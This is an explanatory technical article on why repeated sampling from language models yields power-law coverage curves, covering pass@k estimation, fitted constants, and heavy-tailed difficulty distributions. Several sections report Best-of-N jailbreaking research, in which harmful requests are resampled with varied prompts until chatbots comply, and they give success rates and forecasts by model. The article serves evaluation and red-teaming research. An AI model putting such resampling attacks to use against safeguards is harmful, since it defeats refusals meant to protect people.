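# Why repeated sampling from language models appears to follow power laws, and what that means for extrapolation

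## What repeated sampling is and how its success is measured

Repeated sampling means giving a language model the same problem many times and checking every answer. A model that solves a programming exercise once in a hundred tries will usually fail if it gets one try, but it will probably succeed if it gets five hundred and there is a reliable way to identify a working program. Likewise, a harmful request that a chatbot refuses 99 times out of 100 will probably get through if someone repeats it enough times. In 2024, two groups of researchers reported that success over a whole set of problems grows with the number of tries according to a power law. This raised the hope of using a small sample to predict success at very large numbers of tries.

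### Why the same prompt gives different answers

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. This draw is the "sampling" in repeated sampling. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes ChatGPT's different answers to the same question to this sampling.

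Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, defines temperature as a setting that controls how random the draw is. The software divides the model's raw scores for the tokens by the temperature before it turns them into probabilities. The programming site Real Python explains that a high temperature therefore flattens the distribution and gives unlikely tokens more of a chance. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token, but commercial services can still give different outputs for the same prompt. Thinking Machines traced this mainly to server load, because the number of requests that a server processes together changes the order in which it adds numbers, which changes the rounding errors. Researchers who want many different attempts set the temperature above zero, where the service lets them. Real Python reports that Anthropic's interface now rejects any value except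 1.0 on models released after Claude Opus 4.6.

A model's success rate depends on its settings, including temperature. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced Codex, an early OpenAI programming model, and measured it at many temperatures. For a version with 679 million parameters, the best temperature was 0.2 with one attempt per problem and 0.8 with a hundred. Higher temperatures make the attempts more varied, which matters more than the quality of a typical attempt when only one in a hundred has to work.

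### Attempts, successes and coverage

An attempt is one complete output on one problem. It is often a single program or worked solution, but it can be much longer. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky et al., 2024) tested models on SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software issues from GitHub, where each attempt was a whole session of reading files and editing code. A checker decides whether an attempt passes. The checker may be unit tests, a proof assistant such as Lean, an answer key, or another model acting as judge.

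The single-attempt success rate, p, is the probability that one attempt at a given problem passes. Chen and colleagues show three exercises from HumanEval, their set of 164 hand-written Python problems, with the value of p for the 12-billion-parameter Codex. The value was 0.9 for adding one to every number in a list, 0.17 for summing the odd numbers in even positions, and 0.005 for writing the inverse of a function that scrambles a string in groups of three letters. These values measure difficulty for Codex under those tests, and another model may do better or worse on the same task, as Milletarì and Kundu (2026) point out in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*.

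For one problem, pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts passes, so pass@1 is p. When the problem is a harmful request and success means the model complies, researchers call the same quantity the attack success rate at k, or ASR@k.

Coverage is the expected share of a benchmark's problems that at least one of k attempts solves, and the failure rate at k is one minus coverage. Coverage is also the average of pass@k over the problems. To see this, take M problems and let S_i equal 1 if any of the k attempts solves problem i, and 0 otherwise. Then:

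coverage = E[(S_1 + … + S_M) / M] = (E[S_1] + … + E[S_M]) / M

= (pass@k of problem 1 + … + pass@k of problem M) / M

The first line holds because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations. The second holds because the expectation of a variable that is either 0 or 1 is the probability that it is 1. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) give this derivation in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* They prefer "average success rate" to "coverage" because "coverage" suggests that each problem either is or isn't solved after k attempts, when each has some probability of being solved.

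Training can raise a model's success rate on the first attempt while barely changing its coverage at large k. Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after reinforcement fine-tuning on about 500 business tasks. The average single-attempt success rate rose from 47.9% to 62.4% on the banking tasks, and it also rose in the other four areas. But with five attempts per task, the overall difference between the two versions was no longer statistically significant, and with twenty it had almost vanished. They interpret this as a sign that the training mostly made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve sometimes. Because that consistency may be what matters most for a customer-service agent, they also report a stricter measure, pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed.

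### Two meanings of "best-of-N"

Coverage counts a problem as solved once a correct attempt exists. Somebody, or something, still has to find it.

The term "best-of-N" is used in two ways (N is the number of attempts, written k elsewhere). In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026), it means a complete procedure for answering, in which the model writes N responses, a second model called a reward model scores them, and the top-scoring response becomes the answer. The procedure fails if the reward model gives a wrong response the top score. In the "Best-of-N Jailbreaking" attack of 2024, by the definition that Schaeffer and colleagues quote, the attack succeeds on a prompt if any attempt succeeds. This is ASR@k, which has no selection step.

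A system that selects one attempt can't beat coverage, because it can't select a correct answer that isn't there, and it equals coverage only if its selection is perfect. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) calls the shortfall the generation-verification gap, and it can be large. Codex-S, a version of Codex with extra training on self-contained functions, solved 37.7% of HumanEval problems with one attempt each. With 100 attempts per problem and the unit tests to choose among them, it solved 77.5%. When Chen and colleagues instead chose, from the 100, the attempt whose tokens the model had given the highest average probability, it solved 44.5%.

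Brown and colleagues found a starker case on MATH, a set of competition-style word problems. As Llama-3-8B-Instruct went from 100 to 10,000 attempts per problem, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, while the best result from majority voting or a reward model rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%. The reported power laws describe coverage, so without a reliable checker they give an upper bound on the success rate a user would get.

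### The formula for one problem

One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, the probability that all k of them fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times, and so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If p = 1%, the probability that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 0.37, which leaves a 63% chance of at least one success. Success is not nearly certain because, although 100 attempts produce one success on average, some runs of 100 produce two or three and more than a third produce none. After 500 attempts, the chance of at least one success rises to 99.3%. For any small p, the chance is about 63% after 1/p attempts. The string-unscrambling exercise, with p = 0.005, would need 200 attempts to reach 63%, and its chance after 100 is only 39%.

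*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) explains that independence requires each attempt to be a fresh draw with the same fixed p. This excludes cases where a model reflects on its earlier failures or repairs code after seeing the error messages, and cases where a jailbreaker adapts each prompt to the last refusal.

The formula also applies to only one problem at a time. Using a benchmark's average single-attempt success rate as p gives too high an answer whenever problems differ in difficulty. The three Codex exercises, for example, have an average p of about 0.36, which gives a success rate indistinguishable from 100% at k = 100. Calculating each exercise separately gives nearly 100% for two of them and 39% for the third, an average of 80%. The third exercise accounts for practically all of the remaining failure, and the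 dispute over power laws is largely about such hard problems.

### Estimating pass@k from a finite sample

Nobody knows p exactly, so evaluators have to estimate pass@k from counts. The direct way is to draw k attempts and see whether any passes, but this yields a bare yes or no for each problem and the result is noisy. Chen and colleagues drew a larger number n instead (200 per problem, for k up to 100), counted the c attempts that passed, and computed

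1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no success. Suppose a model makes 10 attempts and one passes. There are 252 ways to choose 5 of the 10, and 126 of them miss the success, so the estimate of pass@5 is 0.5.

This estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the experiment approaches the true value. Each group of k attempts has probability (1 − p)^k of containing only failures, so the expected fraction of groups with only failures is also (1 − p)^k. The same n attempts give an estimate for every k from 1 to n.

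A simpler-looking route is to estimate p as c/n and put it into the formula for one problem. In the example this gives 1 − 0.9^5, or 0.41 instead of 0.5, and the error isn't just bad luck. Consider a problem with p = 1/2, and estimate pass@2, whose true value is 0.75, from two attempts:

| Successes in two attempts | Probability | Estimate from c/n | Unbiased estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
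| 1 | 1/2 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.625 | 0.75 |

Putting c/n into the formula amounts to drawing k attempts from the pool with replacement. The same failure can then be drawn twice, when a different attempt might have been a success. Chen and colleagues found that the underestimate had not fully disappeared even when n was more than five times k. Two teams testing the same model could therefore get different scores just because one drew more samples.

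If no attempt passes, the unbiased estimator returns zero for every k, even though p may be above zero. A problem with p = 1% has no successes in 100 attempts 37% of the time. Making more attempts at each problem is also not a substitute for testing more problems. In a simulation by Milletarì and Kundu with 20 problems and 20 attempts at each, treating the 400 attempts as 400 independent problems gave a standard error of 0.025 for the mean success rate over the wider population of problems, when the correct figure was 0.073.

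The most important limit is that n must be at least k, and preferably larger. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026), a paper on another type of language model, recommends an n of two to four times k for a stable estimate. Brown and colleagues drew 10,000 attempts on each of 128 MATH problems, or 1.28 million outputs for a single model, but 10,000 attempts per problem are still too few to estimate success at k = 100,000 directly. Any estimate for k larger than n is an extrapolation and has to assume something about the shape of the curve.

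### Exponential and power-law decay

For one problem, the failure rate after k attempts is (1 − p)^k, which is exponential in k because each additional attempt multiplies it by the same factor, 1 − p. If the failure rate instead follows a power law, a·k^(−b), each *tenfold increase* in attempts multiplies it by the same factor, 10^(−b). A larger exponent b means that the failure rate falls faster.

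The table shows an exponential with p = 1% and a power law with b = 0.5, both starting at a failure rate of 0.99. The last two columns give the base-10 logarithms, which are the heights of the points on a log-log plot.

| Attempts k | Exponential, 0.99^k | Power law, 0.99·k^(−0.5) | Log of exponential | Log of power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | −0.004 | −0.004 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.31 | −0.04 | −0.50 |
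| 100 | 0.37 | 0.099 | −0.44 | −1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.031 | −4.4 | −1.50 |
| 10,000 | 2 × 10^(−44) | 0.0099 | −44 | −2.00 |

On such a plot, the rows of the table are equally spaced from left to right. The power law drops by 0.5 at every step, so it forms a straight line with slope −b. The exponential stays almost flat at first and then drops steeply, because each step multiplies its logarithm by ten. The power law leaves fewer problems unsolved until about 280 attempts. By 10,000 attempts, it still leaves one problem in a hundred unsolved, while the fraction left by the exponential is too small to measure.

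Papers in this area often plot −log(coverage), using the natural logarithm, instead of the failure rate. The two are nearly equal when failures are rare (a failure rate of 0.1 corresponds to 0.105) but differ considerably when failures are common (0.9 corresponds to 2.3). A line that is straight on one plot may therefore not be straight on the other at small k, where failures are most common.

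## The power laws reported in 2024

Researchers were already drawing many samples and keeping the ones that worked before 2024. Brown and colleagues note that AlphaCode, a system for competitive programming, kept improving up to a million samples per problem. Their own paper, which appeared in July 2024, added a formula for how coverage grows with the number of attempts. A paper on jailbreaking used the same formula that December.

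### Math, proofs and code

Brown and colleagues chose five sets of problems on which an attempt either passes or fails.

| Problem set | Content | Problems | Attempts per problem | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems | 128 | 10,000 | Answer key |
| MATH | Harder word problems | 128 | 10,000 | Answer key |
| MiniF2F-MATH | MATH problems restated as formal theorems | 130 | 10,000 | Lean proof checker |
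| CodeContests | Competitive programming | 140 | 10,000 | Test cases |
| SWE-bench Lite | Real software issues from GitHub | 300 | 250 | Unit tests |

"Large Language Monkeys" tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3-70B-Instruct, Meta models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, on the first four problem sets. The SWE-bench issues were too long for those models, so the paper used DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct there and stopped at 250 attempts per issue to save money. All attempts at a problem used the same prompt and settings, with no earlier attempts included, so it is reasonable to treat them as independent, as the formula for one problem does.

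Coverage rose smoothly on all five sets. On SWE-bench Lite, it rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time, which combined GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 43%. Comparing 250 attempts with one is not quite fair, so the paper also compares costs within one agent framework. Five DeepSeek attempts per issue solved 29.62% for a total of $10.80, while one GPT-4o attempt per issue solved 24.00% for $39 and one Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempt per issue solved 26.70% for $51.

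The better model size for a fixed amount of computation depended on the task. The 8-billion-parameter Llama, which could make more attempts, always had higher coverage than the 70-billion-parameter one on GSM8K, MATH and MiniF2F-MATH, but the larger model was almost always the better choice on CodeContests.

A further experiment, on MATH and CodeContests only, added weaker models, including two of Google's Gemma models and eight from Pythia, a suite of research models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Some of the smallest models improved the most. Pythia-160M solved 0.27% of the MATH problems with one attempt and 57% with 10,000. Gemma-2B went from 0.02% to 7.1% on CodeContests. No Pythia model solved any CodeContests problem in 10,000 attempts, and Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia's training data contained too little code.

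### The fitted formula

Brown and colleagues took the shape of their formula from OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4. OpenAI had found that the average logarithm of the pass rate on coding problems followed a power law in the computation spent on training. Brown and colleagues put the number of attempts in place of training computation, and they averaged over the problems before taking the logarithm, not after. They did not derive the formula from anything about how models solve problems. With the signs arranged so that both constants are positive, it is

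−log(coverage) = a·k^(−b)

or, equivalently,

coverage = exp(−a·k^(−b))

which is why they call it an exponentiated power law. At k = 1 the formula gives a coverage of e^(−a), so a large a means a poor start. The exponent b sets how fast −log(coverage) falls.

When coverage is plotted against the logarithm of k, the formula is an S-shaped curve. The curve is steepest where coverage is 1/e, or about 37%, and is nearly straight around that point. This explains why the coverage of the Llama-3 and Gemma models in the paper grew almost in proportion to the logarithm of k over several orders of magnitude.

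The formula also assumes that the model can solve every problem given enough samples, because coverage approaches 100% as k grows for any positive a and b. No choice of constants can describe the Pythia models on CodeContests, whose coverage was zero throughout.

Brown and colleagues estimated the constants by running a standard curve-fitting routine on about 40 values of k, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale up to 10,000. The formula fit most combinations of model and task well. They say that it is less exact than the scaling laws for training, and that the fit is worst on MiniF2F-MATH, where the measured curve for Llama-3-8B-Instruct clearly departs from the fitted one. They present the fits as early evidence that the benefits of repeated sampling follow a regular pattern.

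### Repeated harmful requests

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) measured how often chatbots eventually comply with harmful requests. They took 159 requests from HarmBench, a public test set, and tried each one in text form up to 10,000 times, stopping early if an attempt succeeded. The prompt varied at random between attempts, so the single-attempt success rate is an average over both the prompt variants and the model's own randomness. GPT-4o graded the responses, and the researchers then reviewed by hand every response it marked as a success.

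Hughes and colleagues fitted the same formula, with the attack success rate in place of coverage, by drawing a straight line through the points on a log-log plot. The line fitted well for many models, and also for requests in images and audio, for which they made up to 7,200 attempts. They describe the behavior as "power-law-like" and report some departures. The curve for GPT-4o bent slightly downward, so success rose a little faster than a power law predicts. The curves for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 flattened at large k. They attribute the flattening to their manual review, which reclassified some apparent successes as failures after sampling for those requests had stopped.

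In Schaeffer and colleagues' plot of the same experiment, however, −log(ASR@k) for Llama 3 8B fell faster than any power law, because every request succeeded within the 10,000 attempts. They therefore give no constants for this model.

In the jailbreaking paper, Hughes and colleagues claim that a power law makes it possible to forecast the success rate with a tenth of the samples. They fitted the formula to the first 1,000 attempts and extrapolated to the full number, 10,000 for text and 7,200 for images and audio. The average error was 4.6 percentage points over all models and input types, and 4.4 points for text alone. By comparison, the measured success rates of the six models in the second table below rose by about 15 points on average between 1,000 and 10,000 text attempts. The forecasts were therefore much better than assuming no further change, but they still missed a substantial part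 of the increase and were consistently too low for the models with the highest final success rates. They also extended the number of attempts by at most a factor of ten. Kazdan and colleagues, who later proposed a different forecasting method, concede that fitting a power law may become more workable with more samples.

### The constants

In February 2025, Schaeffer and colleagues published constants that they had fitted to part of the data from both papers by minimizing the squared error in −log(coverage). The first table lists their values for seven of the eight Pythia models on the 128 MATH problems. The last two columns show the formula's results for those values.

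| Model | a | b | Coverage at k = 1 | Coverage at k = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 8.026 | 0.194 | 0.03% | 26% |
| Pythia 160M | 6.591 | 0.280 | 0.14% | 61% |
| Pythia 410M | 5.524 | 0.286 | 0.40% | 67% |
| Pythia 1B | 5.452 | 0.315 | 0.43% | 74% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 4.104 | 0.336 | 1.7% | 83% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 4.255 | 0.348 | 1.4% | 84% |
| Pythia 12B | 4.113 | 0.370 | 1.6% | 87% |

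For the smallest model, 10,000^(−0.194) is 0.167. Multiplying by 8.026 gives 1.34, and e^(−1.34) is 0.26. For the largest model, 10,000^(−0.370) is 0.033. Multiplying by 4.113 gives 0.136, and e^(−0.136) is 0.87.

Brown and colleagues measured 57% coverage for Pythia-160M at 10,000 attempts, while the fit gives 61%, about five problems too many out of 128. At one attempt, they measured 0.27%, nearly double the fitted value. So a line that looks straight over four orders of magnitude can be off by nearly a factor of two at one end.

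Small differences in b greatly change how many attempts are needed. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) points out that halving a quantity that follows a power law takes 2^(1/b) times as many attempts, regardless of the starting number. To halve −log(coverage), Pythia 12B needs 6.5 times as many attempts and Pythia 70M needs 36 times as many. If both lines continued unchanged beyond the data, Pythia 12B would reach 90% coverage at about 20,000 attempts and Pythia 70M at about 5 billion. Nobody has tested the 5 billion figure, which mainly shows how far Pythia 70M still was from saturation when the sampling ended.

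The exponent describes how −log(coverage) falls as the number of samples grows, not how the failure rate falls. The two quantities are nearly equal only when the failure rate is small. The data for Pythia 70M stop well before that point, since its fitted failure rate falls only from 99.97% to 74% over the whole experiment.

Larger Pythia models always have larger exponents. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) found the same tendency on the HumanEval programming problems, using models trained with different amounts of computation. For a fixed training budget, the negative log of the pass rate was roughly a power law in k, and the power law became steeper as the budget grew.

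This trend fits poorly with another of Brown and colleagues' observations, that the S-shaped curves of models from one family look alike apart from a horizontal shift. With such a shift, moving from one level of coverage to another takes about the same multiple of attempts for each model, and in the fitted formula only a changes, not b. The Pythia curves share a shape only loosely. With their fitted constants, going from 10% to 20% coverage takes 6.3 times as many attempts for the 70M model and 2.6 times as many for the 12B model.

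The fitted exponents for text jailbreaks range from 0.256 to 0.492. Hughes and colleagues published the measured success rates, so readers can compare the fits with them.

| Model | a | b | Fitted ASR at k = 10,000 | Measured ASR at k = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 2.630 | 0.448 | 96% | 92% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.436 | 0.312 | 82% | 78% |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.637 | 0.492 | 96% | 95% |
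| GPT-4o | 3.639 | 0.395 | 91% | 89% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 6.158 | 0.303 | 69% | 64% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.296 | 0.256 | 55% | 50% |

Schaeffer and colleagues mistakenly label the first model "Claude 3.5 Opus", and the error remains in the figures of their conference version. Hughes and colleagues tested Claude 3 Opus.

At the largest k, all six fits are one to five percentage points above the measured rate. The manual review may explain part of this gap, because it lowered some curves at large k. The fitting method may also contribute. −log(ASR@k) is largest at small k, so errors there can dominate the total squared error, and a miss of a few points at large k adds little to it.

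The exponents in the table differ by almost a factor of two. Halving −log(ASR@k) takes about 4 times as many attempts for GPT-4o mini and about 15 times as many for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Hughes and colleagues nevertheless describe the slope as consistent for many models, with most of the variation in the starting level.

### What the average hides

An aggregate curve can still show that individual problems differ in difficulty. If Pythia-160M had the same single-attempt success rate on every MATH problem, equal to the measured average of 0.27%, and attempts were independent, coverage would pass 63% after about 370 attempts and be indistinguishable from 100% long before 10,000. The measured coverage of 57% is possible only if the model's few successes are concentrated on some of the problems while many others have a success rate far below the average.

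The average can follow a straight line even if no individual problem follows a power law, and none does when attempts are independent and each problem has a fixed success rate. The curve also doesn't show whether the unsolved problems are very hard or impossible. On GSM8K, Llama-3-70B-Instruct solved all but one of the 128 problems within 10,000 attempts, and Brown and colleagues found that the answer key for the remaining problem was wrong. In the aggregate curve, that problem looks just like one with a success rate of one in a million.

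A small example with two benchmarks of three problems each shows why this matters for extrapolation. The single-attempt success rates are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 in benchmark A, and 1/2, 1/2 and 0 in benchmark B.

| Attempts k | Coverage of A | Coverage of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 89% | 67% |
| No limit | 100% | 67% |

An evaluator who made only two attempts per problem could not tell these mixtures of difficulty apart, even with thousands of problems of each kind. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) states the general result that success counts from n attempts per problem determine only the first n moments of the difficulty distribution, meaning the averages of p, p² and so on up to p^n. Many distributions can share those averages and still give different coverage for k larger than n. Testing more problems doesn't remove this ambiguity,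 and making more attempts per problem only moves it to larger k.

Along with the aggregate curve, Brown and colleagues published the sampled solutions and a record of whether each one was correct, so other researchers could plot a separate curve for each problem.

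## How exponential curves for single problems average to a power law

If each of k independent attempts has probability p of solving a problem, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially as k grows. Yet in 2024, the average failure rate over a whole benchmark seemed to fall as a power of k, which is far slower. In 2025, Schaeffer and colleagues pointed out that this is puzzling, because the average is made up entirely of exponential curves. They attributed the slower decline to the mix of problems of very different difficulty in a benchmark. As k grows, the easier problems come to contribute almost nothing to the average failure rate, so it depends on increasingly hard ones.

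### A benchmark made of exponentials

Suppose that half of a benchmark's problems have p = 0.1, a quarter have p = 0.01, an eighth have p = 0.001, and so on without end. The last three columns of the table give each group's expected unsolved problems as a percentage of the whole benchmark.

| Single-attempt success rate p | Share of benchmark | Unsolved after 100 attempts | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
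|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.01 | 25% | 9.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.001 | 12.5% | 11.3% | 4.6% | 0.0% |
| 0.0001 | 6.25% | 6.2% | 5.7% | 2.3% |
| All harder groups | 6.25% | 6.2% | 6.2% | 5.9% |
| Whole benchmark | 100% | 32.9% | 16.5% | 8.2% |

Within each group, the failure rate falls exponentially with the number of attempts. The group with p = 0.01 contributes 9.2 percentage points to the total failure rate after 100 attempts and about 0.001 after 1,000. But the total only halves with each tenfold increase in attempts, so it follows a power law with an exponent of about 0.3. Each tenfold increase nearly eliminates one more group, and the remaining groups have the same proportions as before but half the total size.

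The power law continues only if there are always harder groups of problems. If the hardest problems had p = 0.0001, the failure rate would start to fall exponentially somewhere beyond 10,000 attempts. Any benchmark has a finite number of problems, so its failure rate must also eventually fall exponentially, unless some of its problems are impossible.

### The failure rate as an integral

Real success rates don't come in neat groups, so the general version describes the difficulty distribution by a density f(p). The share of problems with success rates between p and p + dp is f(p) dp, and the average failure rate is

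failure rate at k = ∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k f(p) dp

For small p, (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp), which depends only on kp, the average number of successes in k attempts. The chance that a problem is still unsolved is 90% at kp = 0.1, 37% at kp = 1, 0.7% at kp = 5 and 0.005% at kp = 10. After 10,000 attempts, problems with p above 0.1% therefore add almost nothing to the failure rate, however many there are, while nearly all problems with p below 0.001% are still unsolved.

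The failure rate at k is therefore roughly the share of problems with p below 1/k. If the share of problems with p below x is proportional to x^b, the failure rate is roughly proportional to k^(−b). The density of p is the derivative of that share, so it is proportional to p^(b−1).

To get the constant as well, suppose that f(p) = C·p^(b−1) for all p below some small number δ. Problems with p above δ contribute at most (1 − δ)^k, which is exponentially small and can be ignored. For the others, replace (1 − p)^k by e^(−kp) and substitute u = kp:

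∫₀^δ e^(−kp) C p^(b−1) dp = C k^(−b) ∫₀^(kδ) u^(b−1) e^(−u) du

As k grows, the integral on the right approaches a fixed number, Γ(b). This is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to numbers that are not integers. The result is

failure rate at k ≈ C Γ(b) k^(−b)

When the upper limits are set to infinity, this calculation is a standard identity that expresses a power of k as a weighted sum of exponentials. Schaeffer and colleagues present it as a known result. Their references include a 2006 paper on approximating power laws with exponentials and a 2016 MathOverflow post.

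The formula also shows how accurate the rough rule is. The share of problems with p below 1/k is (C/b)·k^(−b), and the failure rate is that share times Γ(b + 1), which lies between 0.89 and 1 for any b between 0 and 1. So if the failure rate after 10,000 attempts is 5%, a little over 5% of the problems have a success rate below one in 10,000.

### The two theorems

Schaeffer and colleagues prove one theorem in each direction. Both theorems use −log(coverage), which nearly equals the failure rate when coverage is close to 100%.

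**Sufficiency.** Suppose there are positive constants b, C, θ and δ such that, for 0 < p < δ, the density equals C·p^(b−1) plus an error of order p^(b−1+θ). Then the ratio of −log(coverage) to C·Γ(b)·k^(−b) tends to 1 as k grows.

A power-law density near p = 0 is necessary for power-law scaling if no positive share of the problems has p exactly zero and the density is continuous near zero, without pathological oscillations. Under these conditions, if −log(coverage) approaches A·k^(−b) in the same sense, for some positive A and b, then the density approaches (A/Γ(b))·p^(b−1) as p goes to zero.

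The error term in the sufficiency theorem allows the density to deviate from an exact power, as long as the deviation becomes negligible near zero. Above δ, the density can have any shape.

As written, the necessity theorem requires the density to be continuous at p = 0 itself, which is impossible for b below 1 because the density then grows without limit as p approaches zero. All the exponents that Schaeffer and colleagues fitted to the 2024 data are below 1, so the condition has to mean continuity just above zero. The theorem also needs its ban on oscillations. For example, a density proportional to p^(b−1)·(1 + sin(1/p)) oscillates faster and faster near zero and never approaches a fixed multiple of p^(b−1), but the oscillations cancel in the integral and the failure rate still follows k^(−b). If the failure rate follows k^(−b), Karamata's Tauberian theorem implies, without either condition,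 that the *share* of problems with p below x is approximately proportional to x^b for small x.

Both theorems describe the limit of very large k, and neither gives the k at which the power law becomes a good approximation. A nearly straight line over a few orders of magnitude doesn't establish that the limit is a power law. A log-normal difficulty distribution, for example, can produce such a line without having the required density near zero.

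### What "heavy-tailed" means here

Schaeffer and colleagues describe the required difficulty distribution as "heavy tailed". The term usually refers to distributions in which very large values are fairly common, such as the distribution of wealth. Success rates can't exceed 1, so here it refers to the left tail and means that the distribution has enough probability near zero to produce a power law.

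If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, it needs 1/p attempts on average to get its first success. If the share of problems with p below x is proportional to x^b, the share that need more than t attempts on average is proportional to t^(−b), so 1/p has a power-law tail. When b is 1 or less, the expected number of attempts to solve a randomly chosen problem is infinite, even though every problem can be solved.

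"Enough probability" may be less than the term suggests. Schaeffer and colleagues work out several examples, including these:

| Difficulty distribution | Failure rate at large k | Type of decay |
|---|---|---|
| All problems have the same p | (1 − p)^k | Exponential |
| Uniform from 0 to c | 1/(ck) | Power law, b = 1 |
| Uniform from a to c, with a > 0 | (1 − a)^(k+1) / ((c − a)(k + 1)) | Exponential, apart from a factor of about 1/k |
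| Density proportional to 1/p from a to c, with a > 0 | Proportional to (1 − a)^k / k | Exponential, apart from a factor of 1/k |
| Beta(α, β) | (Γ(α + β)/Γ(β))·k^(−α) | Power law, b = α |

A uniform distribution of p that starts at zero gives a power law with b = 1, even though it has no excess of hard problems. So does any continuous density with a finite, positive value at zero. An exponent below 1, like those fitted to the 2024 data, requires a density that rises toward infinity as p approaches zero.

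The density proportional to 1/p rises even more steeply than that, but there are no problems below a, so the decay is eventually exponential. Before k reaches 1/a, however, each tenfold increase in attempts lowers the failure rate by about the same *amount*, so coverage grows in proportion to the logarithm of k. Brown and colleagues observed this for some models over several orders of magnitude.

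A few problems with p near zero can determine whether the average curve follows a power law. If p is uniform from 0 to 0.1 across a benchmark, removing the hardest 1% of problems leaves p uniform from 0.001 to 0.1.

| Attempts k | Failure rate, full benchmark | Failure rate without the hardest 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 0.37% |
| 10,000 | 0.10% | 0.000005% |

The two are hard to tell apart at 100 attempts, but at 10,000 their failure rates differ by a factor of about 20,000. A benchmark of 128 problems, the number Brown and colleagues sampled from MATH, would contain only one or two from the hardest 1%.

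The theorems don't explain why a benchmark's success rates should have such a distribution. Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that people who build benchmarks deliberately choose problems with a spread of difficulty, and that researchers are more likely to report an interesting pattern like a power law than its absence. If either conjecture is right, a power law on one benchmark is a weak reason to expect one on another.

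### A worked example with a Beta distribution

The Beta distribution is a convenient model of difficulty because the failure rate averaged over it has an exact formula. Its density is proportional to p^(α−1)·(1 − p)^(β−1). When p is near zero, the second factor is close to 1, so the exponent b equals α. The parameter β mainly controls how rare high success rates are.

In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) simulate a jailbreak test with α = 0.4 and β = 4. The mean success rate is α/(α + β), or 9.1%. About 30% of the problems have p below 1%, 12% have p below 0.1%, and 4.8% have p below 0.01%. The exact failure rate is

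(Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)) · (Γ(β + k)/Γ(α + β + k))

and for large k the second fraction approaches k^(−α), which gives 1.69·k^(−0.4) here. The table compares both with a benchmark in which every problem has the mean success rate.

| Attempts k | Exact failure rate | Power law, 1.69·k^(−0.4) | All problems at p = 9.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.9% | 169% | 90.9% |
| 10 | 59.3% | 67.3% | 38.6% |
| 100 | 26.4% | 26.8% | 0.007% |
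| 1,000 | 10.6% | 10.7% | about 10^(−40)% |
| 10,000 | 4.2% | 4.2% | practically zero |

Both benchmarks have the same average score with one attempt per problem. After 100 attempts, the mixed benchmark has more than a quarter of its problems unsolved, while the uniform one has practically none.

The power law gives an impossible failure rate of more than 100% at k = 1, but it is within half a percentage point of the exact value at k = 100. Feng and colleagues make it more accurate for small k by replacing k with k + β + (α − 1)/2. At k = 10, this replaces 10 with 13.7 and gives a failure rate of 59.3%, which matches the exact value to three digits.

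The example also shows why the average failure rate falls more and more slowly even though each problem's chance of success stays the same on every attempt. The problems that remain unsolved are increasingly the hard ones. Among problems still unsolved after k attempts, the average chance of success on the next attempt is α/(α + β + k), which is 9.1% at the start, 0.38% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 10,000. For large k, this is about α/k. One more attempt per problem therefore removes about that fraction of the remaining failures, which makes the failure rate fall roughly as k^(−α).

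### The price of a small exponent

Halving the failure rate takes 2^(1/b) times as many attempts, which is about ten times as many when the exponent b is 0.3. With the same exponent, reducing the failure rate to a tenth takes 10^(1/b), or about 2,150, times as many.

| Exponent b | Attempts needed to halve failures | Attempts needed to cut failures to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times as many | 10 times as many |
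| 0.5 | 4 times | 100 times |
| 0.4 | 5.7 times | 316 times |
| 0.3 | 10 times | 2,150 times |
| 0.2 | 32 times | 100,000 times |

When the exponent is small, a model needs a very large number of samples to solve the last remaining problems. The same slow improvement helps a defender against repeated jailbreak attempts, because an attacker needs a very large number of attempts to succeed on the last remaining prompts.

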